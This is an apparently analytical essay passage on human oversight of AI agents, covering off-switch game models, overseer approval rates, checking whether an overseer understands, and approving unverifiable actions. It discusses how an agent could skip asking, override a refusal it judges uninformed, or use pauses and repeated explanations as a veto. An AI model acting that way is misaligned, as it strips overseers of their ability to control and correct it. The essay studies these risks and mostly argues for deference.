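Even an accurate record of why the agent made its choice doesn't show what the overseer understood. She can approve the migration without reading it, and an auditor who discovers this next month can't restore the lost orders.

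On all three views, the agent should tell the overseer plainly that today's orders are at risk. The views differ on whether she can still give permission if she doesn't understand the warning. Trust seems a good enough basis for small, reversible steps, but a much poorer one when a mistake would seriously harm others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar scale in medicine, where surgery requires a formal consent procedure but a standard blood test does not.

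### Why an AI might have less reason to ask

An AI could instead treat approval purely as information and ask for it only when the information is worth having. The off-switch game, a simple mathematical model, shows where this leads. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that wants what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It has three options:

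1. Act at once, which is worth U to the human. U is negative if the action is harmful.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. Propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A perfectly rational human allows the action only if it does no harm. Waiting is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which is never less than the robot can get by deciding alone:

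$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0)$$

So the robot has no reason to disable its off switch. If the action might turn out either good or bad, the robot also has a reason to wait, because it can learn from the human's decision.

The argument weakens if the human makes mistakes. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

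$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is how fast this probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains most by waiting when it is unsure and the human reliably tells good actions from bad ones. If the robot expects the action to be good and the human approves everything, both terms are zero, and the robot gains nothing by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

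Realistic approval rates can make asking look pointless. In an invented example, a good command is worth 10 and a harmful one costs 30. Suppose overseers approve 97% of good commands and 86.4% of harmful ones, which are roughly the rates Anthropic found among its users and its paid testers. The average results are:

| Agent's confidence that the command is good | Acts without asking | Asks a perfect overseer | Asks a realistic overseer |
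|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 8.0 | 9.5 | 7.9 |

The more confident agent does slightly better by not asking, because the realistic overseer blocks some good commands and catches few harmful ones. An AI that reasons this way would treat evidence that people approve things they don't understand as a reason to consult them less.

Even a perfectly rational overseer may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI helping a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1 or 2 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on version 1 and 5 on version 2. Version 2 code crashes a version 1 computer, for a payoff of −5, while version 1 code merely fails on a version 2 computer, for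 a payoff of −1.

If the AI always asks but can't tell the human which code it has, she does best by approving only when she has version 2, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs version 1 code without asking, and asks only about version 2 code, the average rises to 1.75. So an AI trying to get the best result for her will sometimes act without asking her.

The AI could address this by telling its overseer which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, it can leave the decision to a rational human without any loss. But they also found cases where allowing limited communication made the AI defer less. An explanation that the overseer only claims to understand is limited communication at best.

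These models assume that the AI shares the human's goals. An AI with the wrong goals could run the same calculation and decide to bypass the person who should stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an agent that is overconfident in its evaluations will be hard to correct. An AI's obedience to a refusal therefore shouldn't depend on its own estimate of how competent the overseer is. The toddler isn't a counterexample, because adults had already decided that the toddler wasn't in charge of the car, so the car didn't have to decide that itself.

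### "You did not understand"

An agent that tests its overseer's understanding also gains an argument for ignoring her. If she refuses the migration and then wrongly predicts what will happen to the lamp order, the agent can conclude that her refusal rests on a mistake and go ahead, even though it chose the question and marked the answer itself. It could also test her only when she refuses, and accept every yes as informed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Plato used the same underlying argument against democracy when he compared citizens to sick people, who should go to a physician.

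A safer rule is that an agent that doubts its overseer's understanding may do less than she has permitted, but never more. It can explain again, take a smaller step or pause. Before the migration, for example, it could tell her that today's orders are at risk, offer to copy them first, or wait for her to ask a colleague. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia, a doctor whose patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should make some effort to explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent.

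An agent could abuse this rule. If it pauses for long at ten o'clock, the migration can't finish by seven, so a pause can work as a veto. It might also answer every refusal with another explanation until the overseer gives in. She should therefore be able to end a pause or a discussion whenever she likes, and after a refusal the agent should explain at most once, unless she asks for more. If she has heard about the orders and says "do it anyway", her permission stands, within the limits set by her employer and the law.

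The rule is hardest to defend when delay causes the harm. Suppose an attacker is copying customer data, and the overseer misreads the alert and tells the agent to leave the server running. People can prepare for this by agreeing beforehand which emergency steps the agent may take without asking. Its authority would then come from their earlier decision rather than from its own judgment of the overseer's answer. They won't foresee every emergency, and in some that they miss, the rule will lead to a loss the agent could have prevented. That seems worth accepting as long as people can't reliably tell whether an agent is right that its overseer is confused.

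### When is a check worth it?

Checking every yes would take too long and would add to approval fatigue. A simple rule compares what a check is likely to save with what it costs. Let q be the chance that the overseer is lost despite saying yes, d the share of such cases that the check catches, L the loss that would result from her misunderstanding, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is qL. With one, it is q(1 − d)L, plus the cost c. The agent should therefore check when

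$$q\,d\,L > c$$

Suppose that q is 0.3, d is 0.8 and c is 5. If L is 100, the check saves 0.3 × 0.8 × 100, or 24, on average. That is well above c, so the agent should check. If L is 10, the check saves only 2.4, and the agent should go ahead on the yes alone. The check breaks even when L is about 21.

L is usually smaller than the worst possible loss. If the migration fails once in fifty attempts and losing the orders would cost 5,000, then L is 100. If the overseer would have approved the plan even with full understanding, her misunderstanding causes no loss, so L is 0.

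Because a yes changes the estimate so little, q is close to the share of overseers who misunderstand such requests in the first place. To measure that share, someone has to check a random sample of approvals, including some that the rule would skip.

The value of d depends on the question. "Are you sure you understand?" will catch few people who are sincerely mistaken. If d is 0.05, the question saves only 1.5 even when L is 100, so it isn't worth asking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking what assumption an approval rests on. The confused overseer might then reply, "That tonight's backup will save the orders."

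Besides taking time, the question will cause needless delays when overseers who do understand fail the check. If one in ten of them fails, and each delay counts as a loss of 20, this adds 0.7 × 0.1 × 20, or 1.4, to c. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring how well people oversee agents is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. This gives overseers who worry about their jobs another reason to hide that they don't understand.

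Making an action reversible can be better than checking. If the agent copies today's orders before it starts, L might fall from 100 to 10, and the check would no longer be worth doing. Researchers, AI developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 gave similar advice for managing agents. Because people can't approve every step, the group recommended that they make decisions at set points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The group would relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

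This approach depends on who estimates the risk. An agent that overlooks a danger will set L too low and skip a check that was needed. The request to send report.csv to the auditor, for example, looked harmless. A company could therefore set minimum values of L for actions such as deleting data, making payments and sending files to outsiders, which the agent could raise but not lower.

### When no overseer could pass

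Suppose an AI rewrites the software that balances a country's electricity supply, and the new design is too complicated for any engineer to follow. A test would only confirm that the overseer doesn't understand it, and neither another explanation nor another overseer would solve the problem. The checking rule is little help, because it works only if discovering the confusion makes it possible to avoid the loss.

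Some philosophers hold that a patient's consent is valid if she had a fair opportunity to understand, even when the risks are too complicated to explain effectively. That standard may settle whether the doctor wronged her, but giving an overseer the same opportunity doesn't protect the millions of people who would lose power if the software failed.

A better solution is to change what the overseer has to understand. She may be able to say what the software is for, which towns it will control, what would count as failure and how to return to the old system. Lumbroso distinguishes between reasons someone can read, reasons someone can challenge because they include what would overturn them, and reasons someone can check against what the agent does. He had AI models build a mobile app in a programming language he never needed to read. He could check that the app did what he wanted, but he could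 only read and challenge the reasons for the technical choices. This is his own account of one project, and a faulty app does far less harm than a blackout.

Different engineers could check different parts of the electricity software. Operators could run it in a simulation and then in one town, with the old system ready to take over. The overseer would approve one stage at a time, knowing whose work she was relying on, and could withdraw her permission after any stage.

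If other AIs do the checking, people may not understand the checks either. The Singapore group warned about this because developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI. Lumbroso adds that when each AI in a chain aims to satisfy the one above it, errors can build up unnoticed. A recorded reason helps because people can examine it at any point in the chain, but only if someone at that point can judge it.

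There may still be some actions that nobody can verify, try out on a small scale or undo. An overseer who approved one would be acting without understanding or well-founded trust. If other people would bear the consequences, the rules should not let any single overseer approve it.
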